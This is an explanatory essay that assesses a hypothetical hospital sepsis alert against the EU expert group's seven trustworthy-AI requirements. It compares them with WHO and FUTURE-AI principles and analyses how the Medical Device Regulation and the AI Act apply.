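# Assessing clinical decision support against the EU expert group's criteria for trustworthy AI

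## Clinical decision support and the EU expert group's seven requirements

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information about a particular patient, such as a risk score or a recommendation, to help with a decision about that patient's care. Doctors and nurses mostly encounter it inside the electronic health record, as a warning, a reminder or a score beside a patient's name. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, a voluntary document that sets seven requirements for artificial intelligence. The requirements are not specific to any field, so anyone applying them to clinical software has to work out what they mean in that setting.

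### What the software does

Researchers built the first computer systems for clinical decision support in the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) divides today's systems into those that use rules written by experts and those that use knowledge a program extracts from data.

A drug-interaction check is the standard example of a written rule. If a patient takes the blood thinner warfarin and the doctor orders an antibiotic that strengthens its effect, the software shows a warning. Anyone can read the rule and see why the warning appeared. Sutton and colleagues report that up to 65% of hospital inpatients receive at least one potentially harmful combination of drugs. However, hospitals differ in which interactions they flag, and many warnings are irrelevant to the patient. Faced with so many warnings, clinicians start to dismiss all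 of them, including important ones, a problem known as alert fatigue.

In a learned risk score, a computer derives the rule from data instead of a person writing it. Epic Systems, a US vendor of electronic health records, supplies a model that estimates how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* describes the first version as a penalised logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about the patient, such as age, laboratory results and medication, and turns the sum into a probability. A computer fits the weights to the records of past patients, and the penalty keeps the weights small so that the formula does not fit quirks of those records.

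The newest kind of decision support is a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text. A doctor gives it the case notes and gets back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. Such models do very well on diagnostic tests when they work alone, but it is less clear whether they make doctors better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, from September 2026, describes one randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, and a later trial that found a modest gain. In a radiology experiment of April 2026, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, doctors who saw a model's list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than doctors without it, a difference well within the range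 of chance. However, the form of the model's advice made a large difference. When assessing decision support, the accuracy that matters is that of the clinician using the software, and the accuracy of the software alone is a poor guide to it.

### A hospital considers a sepsis alert

A hypothetical general hospital admits 20,000 adults a year, of whom 1,400 (7%) have sepsis. Because early treatment saves lives, the hospital is considering software that alerts ward staff to patients at risk. The vendor will quote accuracy figures, and the hospital needs to understand three terms to interpret them.

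Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the software flags. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have sepsis.

Earlier research on admitted patients, which *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites, found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% for the first Epic model at its standard alert setting. If the invented hospital's software did no better, a year there would look like this:

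| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 462 | 3,388 | 3,850 |
| No alert | 938 | 15,212 | 16,150 |
| All patients | 1,400 | 18,600 | 20,000 |

Specificity works out at 82%, but patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by about thirteen to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones. Positive predictive value therefore depends on how common sepsis is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would rise from 12% to about 23% in a hospital where 14% of patients have sepsis.

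Epic has since updated the model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, from February 2026, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems. The area under the curve, which is the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, was between 0.82 and 0.92 (0.5 is no better than chance). The model ranks patients well, but its positive predictive value was still low, its alerts were still a heavy burden, and results varied considerably between institutions.

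Figures like these also depend on what the researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026), the positive predictive value was 14.5% when each hospital stay counted once, but about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one, when every prediction counted separately. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (April 2026) found that a model's measured performance also changed substantially with the definition of sepsis. The hospital should ask the vendor about the counting method and the sepsis definition before it compares products.

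### How the 2018 draft became the 2019 Guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members. According to the European Commission's *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018), they came from academia, business and civil society, and the Commission picked them from nearly 500 applicants. It wanted them to write ethics guidelines for people who build and use AI, and recommendations on policy and investment for the EU's institutions and member states.

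The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its first attempt, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, on 18 December 2018. The draft had two components, five principles and ten requirements. Four of the principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) are familiar to medical students because Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed them for medicine. The fifth, explicability, came from a 2018 project whose first author, the philosopher Luciano Floridi, was also a member of the expert group. The drug maker Bayer had a seat in the group, but the affiliations listed at the back of the draft include no hospital or doctors' association. The group took a broad view of AI, and its trial list of assessment questions had items for rule-based systems as well as for systems that learn, so a drug-interaction check would have been in scope.

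A six-week consultation on the draft guidelines drew more than 500 comments. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, gives the fullest account of how it responded in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. Many commenters complained that the draft mixed law and ethics, and some suspected "ethics-washing", the use of voluntary principles to stave off binding rules. A small legal task force separated the two, which increased the components of trustworthy AI from two to three. Others wanted to know what to do when requirements conflict, and the group added a section on trade-offs. Beneficence, the duty to do good, had been among the most disputed points, and the group removed it from the list of principles.

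The final version reduced the draft's ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them. It combined robustness with safety, privacy with data governance, non-discrimination with "design for all", and human autonomy with human oversight. Transparency and accountability stayed as they were. It also added a heading for societal and environmental well-being; the draft had treated care for the environment as part of avoiding harm.

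The Guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. The group had nine months to produce them, and people both inside and outside the group criticized that deadline. All members signed the final text, though a note on its first page says that not all of them agree with every sentence.

### Three components and four principles

The group defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness covers both the technology and the setting in which people use it, since a well-meant system can still do harm by accident. A system needs all three qualities to be trustworthy.

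The expert group expressly gives no advice on the first component, lawfulness. It assumes that developers and users obey the law and confines its guidance to ethics and robustness. Wellnhofer (2022) makes the same point in *Real-World and Regulatory Perspectives of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*. The main laws for clinical software in the EU are now the Medical Device Regulation, the AI Act and data protection rules. A hospital could satisfy all seven requirements and still be using an illegal product, so it has to check legal compliance separately.

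Four principles underlie the requirements. Respect for human autonomy means that people dealing with an AI system keep control over their own decisions, and that the system does not coerce or manipulate them. In a hospital, this protects both the patient who consents to treatment and the doctor who prescribes it. Prevention of harm covers physical and mental harm, with special care for vulnerable people, including nearly all patients on a ward.

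The Guidelines treat fairness as a matter of both outcomes and procedure. Benefits and burdens should be distributed justly, without unfair bias against any group, and people should be able to contest decisions and seek redress. Explicability means being open about what a system can do and what it is for, and explaining decisions as far as possible to the people they affect. Where nobody can explain a particular output, the expert group recommends other safeguards, such as records that let an auditor retrace what happened.

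Clinicians will notice that beneficence has been dropped. None of the seven requirements directly covers whether patients fare better with the software than without it. The closest is a general statement, under societal well-being, that AI should benefit all human beings. A hospital would want to know first whether a sepsis alert helps patients, and it will have to add that question itself.

### The seven requirements on the ward

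The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the official page for the document, summarises the seven requirements. In clinical terms they come to roughly this:

1. Human agency and oversight. People should be able to make informed decisions, and someone must be able to supervise the system and step in. The risk is that a doctor simply goes along with it. In a 2025 study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors and made no difference to specialists, and biased suggestions wiped out much of the benefit.

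2. Technical robustness and safety. The system should be accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for when it fails. If the sepsis alert goes down at three in the morning, the night nurses need to know that it is down and which manual checks replace it.

3. Privacy and data governance. Besides protecting personal data, the hospital has to control who gets access to the data and make sure the data are good. Sutton and colleagues describe an alert meant to ensure vaccination after removal of the spleen. It relied on the patient's problem list, and for 71% of the patients whose records mentioned the operation, the list did not.

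4. Transparency. Staff should be able to trace how an output came about, get an explanation that suits them, and know the system's limits. Language models make this harder, because, as *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (September 2026) warns, a diagnosis can read convincingly when the facts of the case do not support it.

5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. The system should avoid unfair bias, be accessible to people with disabilities, and involve those it affects. Deleting a sensitive field from the data may not be enough: Wellnhofer points out that even corrupted data can reveal a patient's race without clinical experts noticing.

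6. Societal and environmental well-being. Developers and users should consider the effects on society, on future generations and on the environment. For the sepsis alert that includes the energy the computing uses, and also what happens to nurses' own skill at spotting a deteriorating patient once they have relied on a machine for some years.

7. Accountability. Someone must answer for the system and its results, auditors must be able to examine it, and people it harms need a route to redress. Suppose the alert misses a patient who then dies. The family should be able to find out what score the software gave, who saw it and where to complain. The question of who is at fault when a clinician follows a computer's advice is as old as the first systems of the 1970s.

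The group considers all seven requirements equally important, but they can conflict. If the hospital lowers the score at which the alert sounds, the software catches more cases of sepsis, which improves safety. It also sends out more false alarms, and tired staff who dismiss them automatically are no longer overseeing the software. The Guidelines contain no formula for resolving such conflicts. The group says that whoever makes the trade-off should reason it through and document it, and that the system should not go ahead in that form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

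The Guidelines are voluntary, so hospitals are not obliged to do any of this. They also call for adaptation to each sector. In the December 2018 draft, the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence promised tailored assessment lists for four uses of AI, the first being healthcare diagnosis and treatment. Smuha explains that the deadline left no time to try the list out on such cases, so the group proposed a piloting phase open to organisations from every sector. The pilot ran from June to December 2019 and led in July 2020 to ALTAI, a self-assessment questionnaire for AI in general. A hospital that adopts the Guidelines therefore has to write the medical version itself, including which patient groups it will compare and who on the night shift may switch off the alert.

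## Which criteria to use: the Guidelines beside other ethical lists for medical AI

The expert group left hospitals to adapt its seven requirements to medicine, but hospitals can draw on existing lists. The World Health Organization has published six principles for AI in health, an international panel called FUTURE-AI has published 30 recommendations for medical software, and a 2021 literature review collected 18 principles for AI in hospitals. All three overlap heavily with the Guidelines. The most important gap in the Guidelines is patient benefit, which the seven requirements barely cover.

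### Three lists written for health care

The World Health Organization (WHO) released its principles in June 2021, after work by a panel of 21 outside experts. The UN's telecommunications agency later reissued the text as ITU's *Ethics and governance of artificial intelligence for health* (2022). Its six principles ask that AI for health should:

- respect people's autonomy
- serve their well-being and safety, as well as the public interest
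- be open about how it works, in terms that people can understand
- have someone who answers for it
- include all groups and treat them equitably
- be responsive and sustainable

In the WHO guidance, autonomy means that people stay in control of health systems and medical decisions. WHO also places privacy and informed consent under autonomy, although UN News' *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide* (2021) presented them as a separate principle. The annex for health-care institutions is the most useful part for a hospital, and it begins with the question of whether the technology is necessary and appropriate. The seven requirements do not start with this question because they apply to a system that somebody has already decided to build or buy.

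In 2024 WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in and produce text, images and other kinds of data. The guidance has over 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and healthcare providers, according to a trade press report, MLO's *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for sonographers, highlights WHO's warning about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The hospital needs this guidance if its sepsis software writes a summary of the patient's case, but the guidance does not cover software that only gives a risk score.

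In *Artificial intelligence in hospitals*, Mirbabaie, Hofeditz and colleagues (2021) derived 18 ethical principles from the research literature. In autumn 2020 they searched for papers on AI, health and ethics, narrowed 104 papers to 60, and pooled the 2,433 references in those 60. They then ranked the references by citations per year and extracted the principles from the top 15. Some are familiar, such as privacy, fairness and accountability, while others are closer to daily work on a ward. One of these is that a prediction should come with guidance on what to do next, which for a sepsis alert might mean taking blood cultures and calling a doctor.

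The list has 18 principles, but six of them are each supported by only one paper. Accountability, responsibility and legal liability count as three principles but share one description. Mirbabaie and colleagues complain that most of the papers named principles without defining them. They also interviewed six people with experience of German hospitals, one of whom compared the question of who is responsible for AI errors to the unsettled debate over self-driving cars.

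FUTURE-AI began in 2021 among researchers from five European projects on medical imaging. In *FUTURE-AI* (BMJ, 2025), Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues describe its modified Delphi process, in which experts vote and comment on a text over several rounds while the organisers revise it. Six working groups of three experts drafted 55 recommendations. After a survey of 72 members, these were reduced to 22, mostly by merging some and dropping those that prescribed a particular method. Later rounds raised the number to 30 and widened the scope from imaging to health care in general. The organisers then asked 44 newcomers, including patient advocates and regulatory experts, for criticism, and held four online meetings in June 2023 on the points still in dispute. In the final vote, by 117 experts from 50 countries, every recommendation passed with less than 5% disagreement.

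That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the voters had already helped to shape the text and some of the agreement came from removing disputed points. For example, the panel dropped a proposal that third parties should carry out clinical evaluations, judging it impractical at scale, especially where resources are scarce. This leaves vendors free to evaluate their own products. The process also measured only expert agreement and did not test whether tools built to these recommendations serve patients better.

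Still, the recommendations are far more concrete than those in the other lists. They fall under six principles: fairness, universality (the tool works outside the setting where it was built), traceability (people can document and monitor the tool throughout its life), usability, robustness and explainability. A seventh group of general recommendations covers topics such as privacy, regulation and effects on society. The panel graded each recommendation separately for research prototypes and for tools that clinicians will use on patients.

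Two of them apply directly to the sepsis alert. Under universality, each site should test the tool on its own patients and in its own workflow, and recalibrate it if performance drops. Under traceability, someone should specify which of the clinicians, hospitals, developers and manufacturers are responsible for errors, and patients harmed by an error should have access to compensation.

Lekadir and colleagues argue that another list was necessary because WHO wrote for health ministries and government agencies and did not explore the technical and clinical side, while the expert group's checklist covered AI in general. Their criticism of the expert group is fair, but their criticism of WHO is a little harsh, since the ITU edition has annexes for developers and hospitals as well as ministries.

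### Where the lists agree, and where they only seem to

The table sets the four lists side by side, with the Guidelines' requirements in the left-hand column.

| Guidelines | WHO | Lekadir and colleagues | Mirbabaie and colleagues | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Autonomy | Oversight, under usability | Controllability, vigilance, informed consent | Match on human control; consent to care is not a separate item in the Guidelines |
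| Technical robustness and safety | Well-being and safety | Robustness; safety, under usability | Patient safety, security | Same name, different meaning: robustness is narrower in FUTURE-AI |
| Privacy and data governance | Under autonomy | General recommendation | Privacy | Match |
| Transparency | Transparency, explainability, intelligibility | Explainability; documentation, under traceability | Transparency, explainability | Same name, different meaning: explanations for different people |
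| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Inclusiveness and equity | Fairness | Fairness, avoiding bias | Same name, different meaning: access, equal treatment or equal accuracy |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Public interest; sustainability | General recommendation | None on the environment | Partly missing from the hospital list |
| Accountability | Responsibility and accountability | Under traceability | Accountability, responsibility, liability | Match |
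| None | Well-being | Clinical utility, under usability | Whether and how AI improves care | Patient benefit is missing from the Guidelines |
| None | Suitability of the setting, in the annex | Local clinical validity | Generalisability | No separate requirement in the Guidelines |

Several of these differences would change what a hospital tests. In FUTURE-AI, robustness means that a tool stays accurate when the input data vary, for example because they came from a different laboratory machine. The expert group's definition also includes security and a fallback plan. Explainability in FUTURE-AI means giving clinically meaningful information about the logic behind a result, while in the hospital review it means that patients can understand how the hospital uses AI. A chart of the factors behind a sepsis score might be enough for a doctor but not help the patient understand.

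Fairness is harder still, because even FUTURE-AI's own documents define it differently. The BMJ article defines it as the same performance across individuals and groups, whereas *A glossary of main terms used in the FUTURE-AI guideline* defines it as treating similar individuals, or subgroups, equally. These definitions can conflict. Older patients with sepsis often have no fever, so an alert that applies one formula and one threshold to everybody treats all patients the same but may miss more of the older ones.

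AI ethics in general has the same problem. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena (who co-chaired WHO's expert panel) reviewed 84 documents containing ethical principles for AI. The documents converged on transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility and privacy, but differed widely on what those words mean and how to act on them. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) compares that review with nine others. The largest, by Corrêa and colleagues in 2023, covered 200 guidelines and found 17 principles, and its top five were close to the five in the 2019 review.

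Papademas and colleagues conclude that the most frequent principles across the ten reviews match the seven requirements. Some of the match comes from how they merged terms. They pair societal and environmental well-being with a combined heading of humanity, beneficence and sustainability, which is broad enough to cover almost any principle. Only two of the ten reviews name beneficence as a key principle. Professional responsibility is common in the reviews but has no counterpart among the seven requirements. The reviews probably also cover many of the same documents, so they are not independent confirmations.

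Writers use "explicability" in different senses. When Floridi and his colleagues added it to the principles of medical ethics in 2018, it covered both understanding how a system works and holding someone to account for it. The expert group uses it mainly for openness and explanation, Mirbabaie and colleagues treat it as another word for explainability, and Papademas and colleagues file it under accountability. Kowald, Scher and colleagues (2024) note in *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* that writers also sometimes use "human agency" and "human oversight" as synonyms, although agency is people's control over important parts of their lives and oversight is the supervision of a particular system. For example, a nurse could supervise the sepsis alert perfectly while the patient does not know it exists.

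### What is missing: proof that patients benefit

A sepsis alert could meet all seven requirements and help nobody. It could be accurate, secure and well documented, work equally well for men and women, and let ward staff overrule it at any time. But if the staff would have recognised the same patients just as early without it, the alert only adds thousands of interruptions.

Of the invented hospital's 3,850 alerts a year, 462 concern patients who have sepsis. If doctors have already begun treating 300 of those patients, only 162 alerts, or about one in 24, concern sepsis that is not yet being treated. Sensitivity and positive predictive value would be the same if that number were zero, so accuracy figures cannot show how often the alerts give doctors new information.

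FUTURE-AI covers this under clinical utility. Lekadir and colleagues say that evaluations should compare the tool with the current standard of care and show that it does no harm, for example through a randomised trial. But they allow the benefit to go to the patient, the clinician "and/or" the organisation, and they give reduced costs as an example, so software that saved money and left patients no better off could pass. A hospital that wants to reduce sepsis deaths should write a stricter criterion.

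Health services also use an older tool, health technology assessment (HTA), to decide whether a treatment or device is worth adopting. *ESR Essentials*, a set of practice recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, suggests drawing on FUTURE-AI to extend the HTA Core Model, a standard template for these assessments.

The expert group can reasonably defend leaving benefit out of its criteria. It was writing for every sector, and benefit means something different in a bank and in a hospital. Medical device law also has its own rules on clinical evidence. These reasons justify the omission in a general document, but not in a hospital's own criteria.

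None of the lists settles the question of consent either. Mirbabaie and colleagues cite an argument by Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm that patients should be able to withdraw from evaluation by AI, because treatment depends on a trusting relationship with the doctor. The argument fits a planned diagnosis better than a sepsis alert, which runs in the background for every inpatient and is most useful for those too ill to discuss it. A patient who opted out would lose a possible warning. Telling patients about the software on admission and letting them object seems a fair compromise.

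### Do principles work without a profession behind them?

Brent Mittelstadt, a philosopher of technology, made the best-known case against lists of principles in 2019. He argued that principles work in medicine because doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have professional duties that courts and medical boards enforce. Medicine has also had a long time to work out what its principles mean in practice. AI developers have no comparable common aim, tradition or sanctions, so agreement on principles among them may change very little. Mirbabaie and colleagues describe medicine in a way that fits this argument. They note that most medical graduates still swear an oath derived from the Hippocratic one, and that professional associations set standards for how physicians behave.

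In clinical decision support, the doctor who reads a sepsis alert is under all those duties, but the engineer who chose the alert's default setting is not, even though that setting determines how many patients the software misses. A hospital can partly make up for this in its purchase contract by making payment depend on agreed tests and stating who pays when the software causes harm. The objection is therefore not a reason to abandon the principles, but it does mean that a vendor's signature under them means little without enforceable terms.

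To supply the missing methods, Papademas and colleagues want to replace subjective self-assessment with a calculation. They draw the requirements and their parts as a network and apply PageRank, the algorithm Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them, so that trust in one part passes to the parts connected with it. This gives a number for each requirement. But somebody still has to choose the parts and the links, and the disagreements over meaning reappear in those choices. For the sepsis alert, the hospital would learn more from a count of missed cases in each patient group.

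Other critics objected to the Guidelines themselves. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who belonged to the expert group, wrote in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that industry had dominated the group and that its "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, had been reduced to mere concerns. Critics outside the group also thought industry had softened the text. Papademas and colleagues see a wider danger of ethics-washing in a field that produces many frameworks and few practical methods.

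The loss of the red lines matters little to a hospital, because the debate over them concerned issues such as autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. The EU has also since passed the AI Act, a binding law that draws on the Guidelines. The Guidelines' vagueness is a more serious problem. A vendor can declare its product "transparent", and nobody can disprove this unless the hospital has said beforehand what it will check.

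### Trusting software or relying on it

Some philosophers object to the phrase "trustworthy AI". Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance in a 1986 essay, using the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. On this view, it makes sense to trust only those who can betray us. Joshua Hatherley applied this view to medicine in 2020, arguing that doctors and patients can rely on AI but cannot trust it, and that relying on it heavily could weaken the trust between doctors and patients.

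Katherine Hawley's account of trust leaves more room for trustworthy AI. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, builds on this, while granting that trustworthiness is a contested notion. He counts an AI system as trustworthy if it lives up to documented commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation. Critics can rightly reply that these commitments belong to the vendor, but that probably doesn't trouble the expert group, which also applied the word "trustworthy" to the people and processes around a system.

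Whoever wins that argument, Ferrario draws a practical lesson from an imagined case of triage software in an emergency department during an outbreak of respiratory disease. For about a month, the provider retrains the software overnight on new hospital data and adds new fairness limits and a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same. Ferrario concludes that it is not the same system unless the original commitments allowed for such changes. On this view, a hospital that approved its sepsis alert in January would have to reassess it after a major update in June.

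*Advocating for trust in and trustworthy AI to transform evidence synthesis* also distinguishes trust, which is a perception that users have, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Neither guarantees the other. The FUTURE-AI glossary blurs this distinction by including patients' and clinicians' perceptions of the tool in its definition of trustworthiness. Under that definition, a survey in which nurses praise the sepsis alert would count in its favour, even if the alert were inaccurate and their trust in it therefore dangerous. It makes more sense to check whether staff act on the correct alerts and dismiss the false ones than to ask how they feel about the software.

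### Criteria for the sepsis alert

The invented hospital should keep using the seven requirements to structure its assessment. They cover accountability and wider social effects better than the hospital literature, and using them makes the assessment easier to compare with others in the EU. Most of the detail under each requirement should come from FUTURE-AI, because its recommendations are specific enough to check.

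Before any of that, the hospital should settle whether it needs the software, as in the WHO annex, and whether patients do better with it. These questions come first because transparency doesn't make up for an alert that helps nobody. If the main problem is that blood results reach the ward four hours late, a faster laboratory may save more lives than the software.

The hospital cannot prove the benefit alone. If a fifth of its sepsis patients die and the alert would reduce that to 18%, a trial with the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power) would need about 6,000 sepsis patients in each arm. The hospital treats 1,400 a year, so the trial would take nearly nine years. It should ask the vendor for results from a randomised trial across many hospitals, and use its own patients to check whether the alert finds sepsis there and whether treatment starts sooner. If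 no trial results exist yet, the hospital could join a trial, but it should not record the benefit as proven.

Two smaller items from the hospital literature also belong on the list. Each alert should come with a recommended next step, and patients should know that the software is in use. The hospital also has to define the disputed terms before it invites bids. I would define fairness as equal sensitivity, within a stated margin, for older and younger patients and for women and men, since a missed case does more harm than a needless check.

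## Establishing which laws apply to the system

The expert group took lawfulness for granted, so the hospital has to check it separately. Two EU regulations matter most for the sepsis alert. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 (MDR) covers products with a medical purpose, including software, and the AI Act of 2024 covers artificial intelligence in every sector. Whether the MDR applies is the first question, because the AI Act's strictest rules apply to the alert mainly through the MDR. Data protection law applies whether or not either regulation does.

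### Is the alert a medical device?

Which laws apply depends on what the manufacturer intends the product to do. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would revise the MDR, summarises the current definition. A device can be any instrument, software or other article that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose in human beings, such as diagnosis, treatment, monitoring, prediction or prognosis. The label, instructions, clinical evaluation and sales material are all evidence of that intention. A vendor that advertises earlier detection of sepsis therefore cannot avoid the MDR by stating in the manual that the software is "for information only".

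In December 2017, the Court of Justice of the EU settled the main doubt about software by ruling that it is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even if it never acts on the body. Snitem, the French trade association for medical technology, and Philips France had challenged a French rule requiring national certification for programs that help doctors prescribe. Philips France's intensive-care program already carried the CE marking, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. The court also held that software that only stores or transmits records is not a device, and that if a program has several modules, only those with a medical purpose need the CE marking.

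The ruling fits a drug-interaction check almost exactly, and the same reasoning applies to the sepsis alert because it turns one patient's results into new information about that patient. The court was interpreting the directive that preceded the MDR. The MDR's definition of a medical device adds prediction and prognosis, which strengthens the case for classifying the alert as one.

National authorities explain how to apply the definition in the guidance document MDCG 2019-11, which they revised in June 2025. To count as a medical device, software must do more with data than store, communicate or search it, and must do so for the benefit of individual patients. A ward screen that displays temperatures and blood results as they arrive would fail the first test, and a program that forecasts how many intensive-care beds the hospital will need next month would fail the second. The sepsis alert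 passes both, so it is a medical device, although the health record system it is part of may not be.

### Which risk class does it belong to?

The MDR has four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk). Under Rule 11 of Annex VIII, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa. It moves up to IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration.

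Read literally, this puts the sepsis alert in class III, because a patient whose sepsis goes unnoticed may die. However, the same could be said of a great deal of hospital software. MDCG 2019-11 offers a more graduated reading, which borrows a grid from an international group of regulators. The grid combines the patient's condition with how much weight the software's output carries:

| Patient's condition | Output diagnoses or treats | Output drives care | Output informs care |
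| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

In the regulators' scheme, "driving" care includes picking up early signs of a disease so that staff can decide what to do next. This fits the alert well, and sepsis is a critical condition, so the alert falls in class IIb. A vendor claiming class IIa would have to argue that its alert only informs staff, which is hard to defend when the message tells a nurse to call a doctor.

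Whether a device is class IIb or III affects how much evidence its manufacturer needs. Manufacturers of class III devices must normally carry out clinical investigations, which are studies in patients, while those of IIb devices can more easily rely on existing data. The MDR also requires manufacturers to show clinical benefit, which partly fills the gap left by the seven requirements. But its definition of benefit includes a positive effect on "patient management", so a manufacturer could meet it by showing that an alert speeds up treatment, without showing that fewer patients die. The hospital should therefore still ask for trial results.

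Every class in the grid requires a notified body, so the dispute over classes matters less for the next step. A notified body is an independent organisation that checks a device before the manufacturer may sell it. According to the Commission's proposal, 51 such bodies held a designation under the MDR in December 2025. Staff can check whether one was involved by looking for its four-digit number beside the CE marking.

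A product without a notified body number may still be legal. Under the old directive, manufacturers could certify much of this software themselves as class I. The MDR's transition rules let some of those products stay on sale until the end of 2028 if their design does not change significantly and the manufacturer meets other conditions. An older sepsis alert may therefore be lawful even though no outside body has examined it. The hospital should ask which regime the certificate belongs to and when it expires.

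### Does the AI Act treat it as high-risk?

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, excludes systems that only execute rules written by people. A simple drug-interaction check is therefore probably outside the Act, even though it is a medical device. More elaborate rule-based systems can fall within it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) includes expert systems among the categories of AI that notified bodies may assess.

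The first Epic sepsis model was a penalised logistic regression, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 create some doubt about whether such a model counts as an AI system. One passage excludes certain uses of linear and logistic regression because they do not go beyond basic data processing. But that passage concerns regression used to approximate established optimisation methods, and the guidelines are not binding. A vendor would be rash to rely on the passage for a model that learned its weights from patients' records and predicts disease in new patients.

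If the alert is an AI system, Article 6(1) sets two conditions for the high-risk category. The system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the laws listed in Annex I to the Act, and that law must require a third-party assessment. The alert meets both conditions because the MDR is on the list and the alert needs a notified body. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, reaches the same conclusion for clinical decision support in general and notes that only a narrow group of self-certified devices, such as some in class I, may fall outside the category.

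"High-risk" means different things in the two laws. A class IIa device is low to medium risk under the MDR, but the AI in it is high-risk under the AI Act, as Recital 51 of the Act notes. The AI classification does not move the device into a higher MDR class. In June 2025, national device authorities and the AI Board, made up of member state representatives, issued joint guidance on the two laws (MDCG 2025-6). The guidance treats the laws as complementary and allows manufacturers to combine the paperwork. It predates the 2026 amendment, so the dates it gives are outdated.

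A system can also be high-risk under Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses of AI, including the triage of patients in emergency care. If the hospital's alert also ranked patients as they arrived in the emergency department, it could fall under both annexes. Under the amended Article 43, the provider would then have to follow the MDR's assessment procedure. But the rules for Annex III start eight months earlier than those for medical devices, so a careful vendor would plan for the earlier date.

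### If the hospital builds its own, or doctors use a chatbot

Hospitals with data scientists may prefer to write their own sepsis alert. The MDR exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself from most of its rules, including review by a notified body. The device must still meet the general safety and performance requirements, and the hospital needs a quality management system and public documentation. It may not transfer the device to another legal entity, such as a partner hospital, and must show that no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. Because sepsis software is already on sale, the hospital would need evidence, for example that the available products miss too many older patients on its wards.

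Under the AI Act, this hospital would be a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that putting into service includes supplying a system for one's own use. It is less clear whether the home-built alert is high-risk. Article 6(1) covers only systems that must have a third-party assessment. A device under the exemption does not need one, so on the wording the article would not cover it. This is odd, because the risk to patients is the same whoever wrote the formula. The hospital should ask its national authority whether the alert is high-risk, and meet the high-risk requirements anyway.

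The Act does not cover development work before a system's first use, but it does cover testing in real-world conditions. A hospital that tries its own alert on live wards therefore cannot avoid the Act just by describing the trial as research.

General chatbots are different because their makers do not sell them for medical use. If a doctor pastes case notes into one and asks for possible diagnoses, it does not become a medical device, because the manufacturer did not intend it for that purpose. No notified body has checked it for diagnosis. The hospital is still responsible as a deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, and patient data must not end up anywhere the law forbids.

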